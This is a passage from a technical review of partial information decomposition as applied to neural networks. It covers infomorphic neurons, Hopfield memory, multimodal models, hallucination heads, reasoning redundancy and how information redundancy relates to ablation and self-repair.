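The unrelated feature carries more than twice as much information as the perfect detector but scores about half as high. Under BROJA it would have no redundancy with the label and would score only 0.1. Shared exclusions gives it some redundancy because this measure allows a source with no information about the target to be redundant with another source. The goal still ranks the three outputs correctly here, but under this measure, redundancy with the label doesn't strictly mean relevance to it.

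The trained layer classified 89.7% of test images correctly, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression. Logistic regression sets a ceiling because the label input is zero during testing, which leaves both models with the same formula for the firing probability. The experiment therefore tests whether the goal can find good weights rather than a better classifier. The atoms were also useful for diagnosis. Neurons assigned to easily confused digits had less redundancy and more information unique to the image, which indicates that they were responding to features their label didn't share.

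In a second experiment, eight neurons received images made of eight horizontal bars, each present or absent at random, and each neuron's context was the output of the others. The goal had different weights and rewarded only information unique to the image, so each neuron had to encode something the others didn't. In 298 of 300 networks, the neurons together encoded all eight bars. In the other two, a pair of neurons encoded the same bar, and both had high redundancy and low unique information.

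### Adding lateral input

The digit classifier works only because each neuron receives its own element of the label. If every neuron received the whole label and maximised redundancy with it, they would all tend to encode the same information. The bar experiment avoids this duplication, but its goal does not distinguish relevant from irrelevant information. *What should a neuron aim for?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) combines the two goals by adding a third class of input, $L$, for lateral connections from neurons in the same layer.

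Three sources give 18 atoms, and the unexplained randomness adds one more term, so the goal has 19 weights. The obvious choice is to maximise only the atom {F}{C}, the information that the image and the label each provide but the other neurons don't. With this goal, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons reached 92.8% accuracy on MNIST.

Schneider and colleagues then searched for better weights automatically, with six searches of 1,000 trials each. The chosen goal reached 94.9%. To find out which weights mattered, they set them to zero one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Four were critical:

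| Atom | Weight | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| {F}{C} | 0.98 | rewards information shared by the image and label that other neurons don't provide |
| {F}{L} | −0.99 | penalises information that other neurons also carry and the label doesn't contain |
| {F}{C}{L} | 0.33 | mildly rewards relevant information even if other neurons already carry it |
| {FC}{FL} | −0.97 | penalises information that requires the image together with either the label or the other neurons |

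The positive weight on {F}{C}{L} means that the best goal found allows some redundancy between neurons if the information is relevant. On the colour photographs of CIFAR10, a separate search found a goal in which {F}{C}{L} and {F}{C} were the most important atoms, which suggests that redundancy between neurons matters more there.

With up to 100 hidden neurons, the network was as accurate as one with the same connections trained by backpropagation. Accuracy peaked at 500 neurons and then fell, apparently because too many neurons were adjusting to one another at once. When the researchers limited each neuron to 100 lateral connections, accuracy kept rising and reached 97.5% with 2,000 neurons, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation. In preliminary tests with two hidden layers of 1,600 and 400 neurons, accuracy reached 97.7%.

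On CIFAR10, a network with 100 hidden neurons reached 42.5% accuracy, slightly above the 42.2% from backpropagation. This is weak evidence about harder problems, because such a small network performs poorly however it learns.

### Redundancy as a goal for memory

A Hopfield network is a simple model of associative memory. Each neuron outputs +1 or −1 and repeatedly updates according to the sign of its weighted input from the others. A stored pattern is a state the network settles into. The traditional Hebbian rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and it can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron, compared with a theoretical maximum of 2.

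Makkeh and colleagues had already trained a memory network of this kind that stored 35 patterns in 100 neurons. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) begins by using PID to examine an ordinary Hebbian network of 500 neurons. The two sources were a neuron's input from the rest of the network (its recurrent input) and the correct value for that neuron in the pattern. Redundancy was high as long as the network could recall its patterns. When the number of patterns exceeded the network's capacity, redundancy fell and information unique to the recurrent input rose.

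They then trained networks of 100 neurons to maximise this redundancy directly, and compared this goal with ones built from ordinary mutual information. The table lists the capacities.

| Learning method | What it rewards | Patterns per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | – | 0.14 |
| Redundancy | Red | 1.59 |
| Information from the correct value | Red + its unique information | 1.62 |
| Information from both inputs together | all four atoms | 0.85 |
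| Interaction information | Red − Syn | none |
| Information from the recurrent input | Red + its unique information | none |
| Best weights from a search | a weighted mixture | 1.70 |

Networks trained to maximize redundancy store more than ten times as many patterns as networks trained with the Hebbian rule, and they also outperform those trained with two other high-capacity methods. Training on interaction information, which rewards redundancy but necessarily penalizes synergy, failed. This supports Wibral's case for weighting redundancy and synergy separately.

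Maximising the information that the correct value carries about the output works as well as maximising redundancy, and it needs no PID. Kay's older family of goals already includes this goal, with $a=c=1$ and $b=0$. Blümel and colleagues argue that it works because it implicitly maximises redundancy. Below capacity, almost all of the information is redundant. Above capacity, the information stays high, but unique information replaces the redundancy and recall fails. This explanation is reasonable, and it makes PID useful for understanding why the goal works.

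The connection between redundancy and recall is also partly built in. Blümel and colleagues prove that, for a neuron with a hard threshold, redundancy is highest when the recurrent input always falls on the correct side of the threshold, which is also what the neuron needs to recall its value. High redundancy in a working Hopfield network is therefore another way of describing successful recall, whatever rule set the weights.

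The researchers measured capacity by starting each network in an exact stored pattern and checking that it stayed close to it. They tested recovery from corrupted patterns separately. Above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, none of the methods tolerated more than a tiny amount of corruption. At 1.59 patterns per neuron, the network can hold a pattern it starts in but can barely correct a corrupted one, and correcting corrupted patterns is the main purpose of associative memory.

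### How interpretable the goals are

A researcher can put an infomorphic neuron's goal into words, such as "carry information that the image and label share but the other neurons lack", which is not possible for individual neurons trained with backpropagation. Such descriptions can be a good guide to choosing goals. On MNIST, the goal chosen by reasoning alone came within about two percentage points of the optimised goal's accuracy.

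A neuron's goal doesn't reveal what it has learned, however. Two neurons with the same goal can respond to different strokes of a digit, and the usual inspection methods are needed to find out which strokes. Schneider and colleagues likewise say their results show what kind of information processing a class of problems needs, not how a network solves a particular task.

Inferring what a task requires from optimised weights is also risky. Two of the best Hopfield goals had capacities of 1.68 and 1.70, which are hard to tell apart given their confidence intervals. One goal weighted the unique information from the correct value at −0.27 and synergy at −0.77, while the other weighted them at 0.48 and 0.04. Quite different goals can therefore work about equally well, and the meaning of each weight also depends on the redundancy measure.

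### Computing cost and biological plausibility

The estimation problem grows quickly with the number of input classes. Schneider and colleagues sort each class into 20 levels, which gives 400 possible combinations for two classes and 8,000 for three. A batch of 1,024 images can cover at most about an eighth of the 8,000. Accuracy stayed much the same when they changed the batch size, so learning seems to tolerate rough estimates. Makkeh and colleagues suggest adding a fourth input class so that neurons could combine two sensory streams, but this would mean 160,000 combinations and 166 atoms.

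Gutknecht and colleagues derive two averages from ordinary entropies, without calculating the atoms. These averages couldn't replace the current goals, though, because they cannot isolate an individual atom such as {F}{C}.

Training also takes a lot of computation for networks this small. Each search for goal weights for a hidden layer of 100 neurons took up to 12 hours on a machine with two high-end graphics processors. The Hopfield networks needed 5,000 passes through the patterns, compared with one for the Hebbian rule. Language models are far larger than any network in these experiments.

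Makkeh and colleagues calculate the gradient as if the distribution of inputs stayed fixed, although it shifts as the weights change. Schneider and colleagues do the same and say they have no strong theoretical reason for it beyond that it works. Blümel and colleagues replace hard bins with smooth ones so that the gradient can include this shift.

Like biological neurons, infomorphic neurons learn from local signals and keep different kinds of input separate. In most of Schneider's experiments, however, every hidden neuron receives the correct label directly. The researchers also tried replacing the label with more realistic feedback from the output layer. Networks trained with this feedback were less accurate with 100 hidden neurons but worked well with larger layers.

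The learning rule is harder to reconcile with biology. In the first digit experiment, each neuron had to keep a table of about 40,000 combinations of input values. Makkeh and colleagues point out that a two-dimensional Gaussian approximation would need only five numbers, although classification may need a more flexible distribution. Schneider and colleagues consider the gradients almost certainly too complex for biological tissue to compute. They suggest that real neurons might optimize similar goals through simpler approximations, but none of the three studies tests one.

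## Decomposing what inputs contribute: modalities, prompts and reasoning

In an infomorphic neuron, the sources are the neuron's own classes of input. For a whole model, the sources can be a picture and a question about it, and the target can be the model's answer. The atoms then show whether information about the answer comes from the picture alone, the question alone, either one, or only the two together. Most of this work concerns multimodal models, which take more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images and sound.

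### What a dataset requires

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) takes two modalities as the sources and the correct label as the target, and computes BROJA's atoms with its CVX and BATCH estimators. The atoms describe the data and don't depend on any model later trained on it. The table gives the estimates, in bits, for six datasets.

| Dataset | Sources | Redundant | Unique to one source | Unique to the other | Synergistic | Largest atom in people's ratings |
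|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | image and sound of a digit | 0.10 | 0.97 (image) | 0.03 | 0.08 | unique (image) |
| VQA 2.0 | photograph and question | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 | synergistic |
| CLEVR | image and question | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 | synergistic |
| MOSEI | language and a non-verbal channel | 0.26 | 0.49 (language) | 0.03 | 0.04 | redundant |
| MUStARD | language and a non-verbal channel | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | unique (language) |
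| MIMIC | two kinds of hospital record | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 | – |

The two question-answering datasets have by far the most synergy. The designers of VQA 2.0 paired the same question with different photographs that have different answers, so the question alone isn't enough to answer it. Synergy is also the largest atom for MUStARD, the sarcasm dataset, which makes sense because sarcasm often involves a contradiction between the words and how someone says them.

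To check the estimates, Liang and colleagues had three people rate 50 examples from each of six datasets on a scale from 0 to 5 for each kind of interaction. They then rescaled the ratings to the same total as the estimated atoms, so the comparison tests only proportions. They count four datasets as matches, but in one of these, MOSEI, redundancy is highest in the ratings, while information unique to language is highest in the estimates. The two agree there only in that language is the stronger modality.

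The raters agreed well overall (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But on MUStARD and UR-FUNNY, they agreed slightly less than expected by chance about synergy and information unique to language. Human judgement therefore can't confirm the estimates for sarcasm or humour.

Tests on synthetic data suggest that the estimators are better at identifying the main kind of interaction than at measuring its size. When the label depended only on information that both sources shared, the true redundancy was 0.58 bits, but BATCH estimated 0.29 bits and CVX estimated 0.16.

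### What a trained model uses

To study a trained model, Liang and colleagues replace the label with the model's prediction. The decomposition for the predictions can differ from the one for the labels. Suppose a dataset asks about the colour of fruit, and the bananas in the photographs are green as often as yellow. Answering correctly requires both the photograph and the question. A model that answers "yellow" whenever the question mentions a banana uses only the question, so the information about its predictions is unique to the text.

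Model totals were consistently higher than dataset totals. This makes sense because a model's prediction is normally a fixed function of its inputs, while a label may depend on things that neither input contains. It also means that a model's total is the entropy of its predictions, so a model that splits its predictions evenly between two classes has 1 bit of information to decompose, even if every prediction is wrong. The total therefore can't be a good indicator of test accuracy for every model, although Liang and colleagues found that it was one in their results.

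They compared ten ways of combining modalities inside a model. On average, the models captured 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of unique information and 0.21 of synergy, and they conclude that synergy is the hardest to capture. The accuracy figures support this less clearly, since average accuracy was 73% on datasets built around redundancy and 68% on those built around either unique information or synergy. The estimator, BATCH, may also exaggerate the difference, since it recovered half the redundancy in a purely redundant dataset but only about a quarter of the synergy in a purely synergistic one.

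The practical aim is to choose a model for a new dataset without training all the candidates on it. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the share of each atom in the new dataset.
2. Find the most similar of ten synthetic datasets, by adding up the differences between the shares.
3. Recommend the three kinds of model that did best on that synthetic dataset.

On six real datasets, the recommended models reached 95% to 100% of the accuracy of the best available model. This result would be more convincing with a random baseline for comparison, because three models picked at random out of ten would include the best one 30% of the time, and several kinds of model often have similar accuracy.

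The same decomposition can show which measurements matter in medicine. For lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour, the only atom clearly above zero was the 0.06 bits unique to genetic data, which suggests that the microscope images added nothing useful about survival. For pancreatic cancer, Liang and colleagues estimated 0.15 bits of synergy between images and genetic data, but with only 209 patients, some of that synergy could come from bias in the estimate.

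### Bounds when nobody has labelled the pairs

These estimates require examples that have both inputs and a label. Researchers often have labelled images, labelled text and many unlabelled image-text pairs instead. Liang and other co-authors derived bounds on synergy for this case in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*.

Only the synergy is in doubt, because BROJA's redundant and unique atoms depend only on how each source relates to the label. Two simple bounds follow from the definitions. Redundancy minus synergy equals $I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2|Y)$, and the last term can't be negative, so

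$$\text{Syn} \ge \text{Red} - I(X_1;X_2).$$

The joint information also can't exceed the entropy of the label, so

$$\text{Syn} \le H(Y) - \text{Red} - \text{Unq}_1 - \text{Unq}_2.$$

Unlabelled pairs are enough to estimate $I(X_1;X_2)$. Three familiar systems show how much the bounds reveal.

| System | Lower bound | True synergy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
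| Cat and dog neurons | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.469 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lower bound is most useful when both sources predict the label but are almost unrelated to each other, as in the AND gate, because such sources must have some synergy.

For the XOR, the bounds allow anything from zero to one bit of synergy. No method using the same data could narrow this range, because a label set by a coin flip, independent of both sources, would give every pair of variables the same probabilities as the XOR does. Telling the two cases apart requires some examples that include both sources and the label.

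### Vision-language models on multiple-choice questions

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, decomposed the answers of 26 open language models that also accept images, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The sources were the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and the target was the probability the model gave to each answer option. The atoms don't depend on which answers are correct. To get the model's answer from one modality alone, they replaced the other's embeddings with random noise of the same mean and variance. They then estimated BROJA's atoms with BATCH.

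Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, a hallucination test that asks whether an object is in the picture. It was lower on Reefknot, another hallucination test, and on PMC-VQA, which requires medical knowledge. On those two, more of the information was unique to the text. Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate on MMBench and POPE (rank correlation about 0.75). The correlation was weaker on PMC-VQA (0.43) and not statistically significant on Reefknot (0.36).

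As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured how much accuracy fell. Models with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA.

The multiple-choice format explains much of this. The question and its options are in the text, so the picture alone carries almost no information about which option is correct. Its redundant and unique atoms therefore have to be small, as they were, and everything the picture adds counts as synergy. Since synergy in these experiments is close to a measure of how much the picture affects the answer, it isn't surprising that it predicts the damage from removing the picture.

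Some differences between models are still informative:

- **Families.** The Qwen and InternVL models had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. These preferences persisted across the question sets.
- **Size.** Larger versions that gained more accuracy tended to gain more synergy, but not always. Accuracy rose slightly between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL while the share of synergy fell.
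- **Training.** The researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5, which learns in two stages. Synergy stayed low while the model learned to align image and text embeddings, and rose when it learned to follow instructions about images.
- **Layers.** They converted each layer's state into a prediction using the model's own output layer. Synergy usually appeared in the middle to late layers and rose sharply at the last one. Information unique to the text peaked just before that.

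*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) also decomposes vision and language layer by layer, and *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) decomposes the contributions of whole modalities.

### Does low synergy mean that a model ignores an input?

A model can have low synergy and still use both of its modalities. Four toy models show when this happens. Each receives one bit from an image and one from a text, and the atoms follow the BROJA definition.

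| Model's output | Image and text bits | Redundant | Unique to image | Unique to text | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies the image bit | independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reports both bits | independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| copies the image bit | always equal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| says whether the bits differ | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model that reports both bits uses both modalities fully but has no synergy. MMI would assign 1 bit of synergy to its output, the two-bit copy, so the inference also depends on the redundancy measure.

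The reverse inference is safer. If a model uses only the image, the text adds nothing once the image is known, and the synergy is exactly zero. True synergy above zero therefore proves that the model uses both inputs, although an estimate above zero may be due only to sampling bias.

A better sign that a model ignores the image is that the synergy and the information unique to the image are both zero. Their sum is the conditional mutual information between image and output given the text, which can be computed without a redundancy measure. This test fails when the image and text always agree, as they do for the third model in the table, because that model's atoms would be the same if it read only the text. To tell whether it uses the image, an experimenter would have to give it an image and a text that disagree.

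Liang and colleagues found the same thing in trained models when they removed one modality. Accuracy fell most in models with a lot of information unique to that modality (correlation 0.8). Some models with little unique information also lost accuracy, and among these the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). In the multiple-choice tests of vision-language models, low synergy suggests that the picture matters little, but only because the picture's unique information is close to zero in that format.

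### Two kinds of redundant head

Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, describing things that aren't in the picture. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, look for the cause in individual attention heads. Before classifying the heads, they filter out two kinds that they call redundant:

- **Causally redundant heads.** The researchers replace a head's output with random noise that has the same mean and covariance, and measure how much the layer's output changes direction. A head is causally redundant if its effect is more than three standard deviations below the layer's average.
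- **Information redundant heads.** They compute the head's output with both inputs intact, with the image masked, with the text masked, and with both masked. A head is information redundant if masking both changes its output unusually little, again by the three-standard-deviation rule.

The filters identify different heads. A head may respond strongly to the image and text but barely affect the layer's output, or it may affect the output in the same way whatever the inputs are. Neither filter tests for redundancy in the PID sense, because neither checks whether another head carries the same information. "Inactive" would be a more accurate name for both kinds of head.

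The threshold is also very strict. Qin and colleagues report that the effects of heads are roughly normally distributed, in which case only about one head in 740 would fall at least three standard deviations below the average, or one or two of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE, the method scored 87.84 with the causal filter and 87.89 with a threshold so low that no head could fail it. In a separate comparison, it scored 86.89 without the noise test. The last two figures seem to describe the same set-up, so one of them may be an error.

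The remaining heads each receive a visual score and a language score. The language score is high if the head's output stays similar when the image is masked, and the visual score is high if the output stays similar when the text is masked. Heads with an unusually lopsided ratio of the two scores are classed as visual or language heads, and the rest as "synergy heads".

This name is misleading. If the image and text carry the same information, a head may give the same output whichever one is missing. Its two scores are then equal, so it counts as a synergy head even though the information is redundant. A head that responds only to the combination of image and text scores zero on both, so its ratio is undefined. Qin and colleagues also calculate a synergy score, but they don't use it to classify heads. They point out that it approximates synergy minus redundancy, which is interaction information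 with the opposite sign from the one used here.

The heads in this mixed group behave differently when a model hallucinates. Their average visual and language shares were 0.43 and 0.54 for correct words, and 0.28 and 0.62 for hallucinated words. The difference persisted when the researchers masked inputs in other ways, including swapping in tokens from another image or text. The number and strength of purely visual or purely language heads had no strong relation to hallucination.

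They then scaled the image and text parts of each mixed head to a fixed visual share, usually between 0.4 and 0.6. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object fell from 51.0% to 36.9%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which hallucinated less to begin with, it fell from 27.2% to 23.3%.

Changing the heads affects hallucination in these interventions, but the results don't fully support the explanation that the heads receive too little visual information. With a visual share of 0.3, about the level the researchers measured during hallucination, LLaVA's hallucination rate still fell from 51.0% to 39.0%. Most of the benefit may come from holding the ratio constant rather than from increasing the image's share.

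### Words in a prompt

The sources can also be parts of a single text. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt. In 2024, Dewan and colleagues applied PID to these models with DiffusionPID, a method that examines pairs of words in the prompt. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and a second word such as "feathers" can determine which one the picture shows. Two near-synonyms would be largely redundant.

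Riedl and Rosas describe related work on diffusion transformers in which synergy between parts of the prompt marks compositional generation, where the image must combine several described elements.

### Steps in a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text can be long and repetitive. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses PID to find the repetition. The two sources are the text of all the preceding steps and the text of the current step, and the target is the final answer, so none of the variables is an activation inside the model.

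A single piece of reasoning can't supply probabilities, so the method, called SLIDER, first creates up to 50 versions of each problem. A second language model changes the numbers in the problem and its solution but keeps the steps in the same order. A small text encoder turns the preceding steps, the current step and the answer into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts each of the three into ten groups. CVX then computes BROJA's atoms. A step counts as repetitive if

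$$\text{Red} - \eta\,\max(\text{Unq}_{\text{current}}, \text{Syn}) > 0,$$

where $\eta$ is at least 1. The score for a whole piece of reasoning is the number of repetitive steps.

On PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators have marked redundant steps, the method was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for text similarity and 48.4% for a measure based on ordinary information gain. The score also increased with the length of the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.95 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1.

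The correlations with length are less impressive than they look, partly because the score counts steps and longer reasoning usually has more of them. Halder and colleagues also averaged the scores within groups of solutions of similar length, which removes much of the variation between individual solutions.

Sampling bias is a more serious problem because it can inflate the synergy estimate. Three variables with ten groups each need a table of 1,000 cells, and 50 versions of a problem can fill at most 50 of them. In a test on a problem with 1,000 versions, estimated synergy for one step rose from 0.12 to 0.34 bits when the number of groups doubled from 10 to 20. The order of redundancy and unique information did not change for any step the researchers examined.

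Computing the information exactly would also misclassify some steps. Suppose the steps calculate $3x$, then $2y$, then $3x+2y$, which is the answer. The first two steps already determine the sum, so all the information in the last step is redundant, and the formula marks it as repetitive even though it produces the answer. On real problems, SLIDER found that such steps had a lot of unique information, which is possible only because the encoder and the clustering lose the exact numbers in the earlier text. The method's results therefore depend on what the encoder loses. Halder and colleagues list sensitivity to the encoder and the clustering among its limitations.

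They also used the scores to choose training data. For each of 1,000 problems, they had one solution from QwQ-32B and one from DeepSeek-R1's distilled version, and they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different selections of these solutions. Training on less repetitive solutions made the model's own solutions shorter, and accuracy stayed in a similar range. Because the score follows length so closely, choosing the shorter solution for each problem might work just as well without any decomposition.

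## Why redundant information need not mean redundant components

Halder and colleagues use redundancy to find reasoning steps that repeat what came before, but redundancy between two components of a network doesn't show that either can be removed without harm. If two attention heads carry the same information, an observer could learn the same thing from either head. Whether the network still works without one of them depends on how later layers use the two heads, and no PID atom measures that.

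### Two copies and three readouts

Let $Y$ be a fair bit, and let units $A$ and $B$ in the same layer each copy it. $A$ and $B$ then carry 1 bit of redundant information about $Y$ and no unique or synergistic information, which is uncontroversial. A readout unit in the next layer could produce the network's answer by copying $A$ and ignoring $B$, by computing $A$ OR $B$, or by computing $A$ AND $B$. $A$ and $B$ are equal on every normal input, so all three readouts answer $Y$. The three networks have the same activations and answers, so they have the same decomposition, whether the target is the label or the output.

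Zeroing the units gives three different results. The table shows the remaining accuracy. A readout that fails always answers 0, which is right for half the inputs.

| Readout | $A$ zeroed | $B$ zeroed | Both zeroed | Apparent role of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 50% | 100% | 50% | only $A$ matters |
| $A$ OR $B$ | 100% | 100% | 50% | either can replace the other |
| $A$ AND $B$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | both are necessary |

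The readouts differ only in their outputs when $A$ and $B$ disagree. Normal inputs never make $A$ and $B$ disagree, so no sample of normal activations, however large, can distinguish the three networks.

The roles in the last column also depend on the replacement value. If an experimenter sets $A$ to 1 instead of 0, the two patterns swap. The OR readout always outputs 1 and is right half the time, while the AND readout copies $B$ and is always right.

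### What the decomposition leaves out

Mutual information measures what an observer could learn by knowing the joint probabilities and making the best use of them. If $A$ is removed, this observer can use $B$ instead, but a trained readout has fixed weights and can't switch. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe two identical neurons as redundant because either can replace the other with adjusted outgoing weights, but an ordinary ablation experiment leaves those weights unchanged.

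A probe can also miss the copy of redundant information that a network uses. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, consider a network that encodes a property identically in two neurons. The probe may learn to read one neuron while the network uses the other, so editing the activations through the probe has no effect. They randomly mask some of the probe's inputs during training so that it has to use every copy. Using probes to tell an image classifier whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle raised its accuracy from about 51% to 53% without masking and to 54% with it. In a driving simulation, masking made no significant difference, so the evidence that duplicate encodings mattered in these networks is slight.

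Redundancy is also relative to a target. Suppose $A$ holds $Y$ and a second bit $Z$, while $B$ holds only $Y$. The two units are completely redundant about $Y$, but if the network's answer also depends on $Z$, removing $A$ damages the answer.

PID also doesn't measure whether a component pushes the network toward the right answer or away from it. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both +1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no, and the network answers according to the sign of $A - 0.4B$. PID again gives 1 bit of redundancy, but zeroing $B$ makes the network more confident in the right answer, while zeroing $A$ makes every answer wrong.

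Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons in fully connected image classifiers by their mutual information with the class, then zeroed them in order. When they ranked a whole network at once, removing the least informative neurons did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of those neurons were in the first layer and detected general features that later layers needed. Within a single layer, mutual information was a useful guide in networks with ReLU activations, but less so with sigmoid activations or batch normalisation.

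Even within a layer, redundancy made ranking neurons by information a less reliable guide to their importance. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers had to remove roughly the 250 most informative neurons to destroy classification, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. They proposed PID as a remedy because it can detect such overlap. But the three readouts show that even an exact decomposition would not determine which removals harm performance.

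### Independent units that can replace each other

Components can also be interchangeable without carrying the same information. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard philosophical example of overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

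Suppose a network computes $A$ OR $B$ from two independent units, each on for 90% of inputs. Zeroing either unit changes the answer on only 9% of inputs, while zeroing both changes it on 99%. By ablation, the units are close to interchangeable. But under the BROJA measure, 0.047 of the 0.081 bits they jointly carry about the answer are synergistic, so an analyst who relied on PID would expect the network to depend on having both.

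Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet found simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effect, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Besides removing a component, Mueller recommends testing it by injecting its activation on an input where it is normally inactive.

Patching a unit and deleting it can have completely different effects. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies an idealised network in which each unit adds to a score and the sign of the score decides the answer. Patching a unit changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while deleting it changes the score by its whole contribution on the current prompt. Neither change limits the size of the other.

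For example, let the score be the sum of two units' outputs minus 1.4. On one prompt each unit outputs 1.7, so the score is 2 and the answer is yes. On another prompt each outputs 0.2, so the score is −1 and the answer is no. Patching either unit from the first prompt into the second gives 1.7 + 0.2 − 1.4 = 0.5, which flips the answer to yes and makes the unit look decisive. Zeroing either unit gives 0.3 on the first prompt and −1.2 on the second, so neither answer changes and the unit looks dispensable. Khemais points out that this resembles self-repair, although nothing in the idealised network compensates for the loss.

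### Self-repair after ablation

In a real network, removing a component can change what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the predicted token's score, and by how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablation can also break later layers, which should make the fall larger.

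When the researchers ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the predicted token, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing components can't explain this compensation.

A toy network shows how self-repair can make PID results misleading. Let $A$ copy $Y$, and let $B$, in a later layer, copy $Y$ only when $A$ is 0. The readout is $A$ OR $B$. On normal inputs $B$ is always 0, so it carries no information, and PID assigns the whole bit to $A$ as unique information. But if an experimenter zeroes $A$, $B$ copies $Y$ instead and every answer stays correct. The ablation results match those of the OR readout with two copies, where PID yields only redundancy.

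Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup unit can be indistinguishable from a useless one while the network is intact. The two can have the same activations, the same effect on the output when slightly perturbed, and no effect when ablated alone.

The main test case is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". The intact model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name, and ablating the three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

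To find the backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each of the other heads twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A random backup ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed a different set of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not only on how much damage their removal does. However, the labels favour the method because earlier researchers identified these backups by a similar comparison. The method also requires knowing the main heads in advance.

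The change after ablation may not be a special response to damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength of this signal instead of deleting it. On their scale, 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement.

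The researchers tested 81 downstream neurons and directions, and for 68 of them the effect on the verdict varied reliably and almost linearly with the strength of the signal. Of these, 52 were counterweights, whose contribution moved in the opposite direction to the signal. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one neuron opposed the correct verdict in the intact model but supported it once the researchers had reversed the signal far enough. The nearly linear relationship suggests that the counterweights oppose the signal in a fixed way, and that ablation removes this opposition. The effect of a backup that switched on after damage would stay level and then jump.

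The evidence doesn't cover every kind of repair. Ahmad and colleagues tested neurons that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the linear relationship holds only within the signal's normal range. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule.

### The damage no readout can avoid

Gutknecht and colleagues give a bound that connects information to ablation. For each source it uses the part of the average degree of vulnerability that depends on that source,

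$$v_j = \frac{I(X_j;Y|X_{-j})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)},$$

which is the share of the joint information that is unavailable without $X_j$. They define an ablation as replacing $X_j$ with a value that is independent of the target and of all the sources. The replacement reveals nothing about $Y$, and the other sources still reveal what they did before. The uncertainty that remains after the ablation is therefore

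$$H(Y|X_{-j}) = H(Y|X_1,\dots,X_n) + v_j\, I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y).$$

This is the ablation identity. Processing the surviving sources cannot reduce this uncertainty, so rescaling them to compensate for the missing unit recovers no information.

Fano's inequality converts uncertainty into errors. A classifier that chooses among $M$ classes and is wrong with probability $p$ leaves at most

$$\varphi(p) = h(p) + p\log_2(M-1)$$

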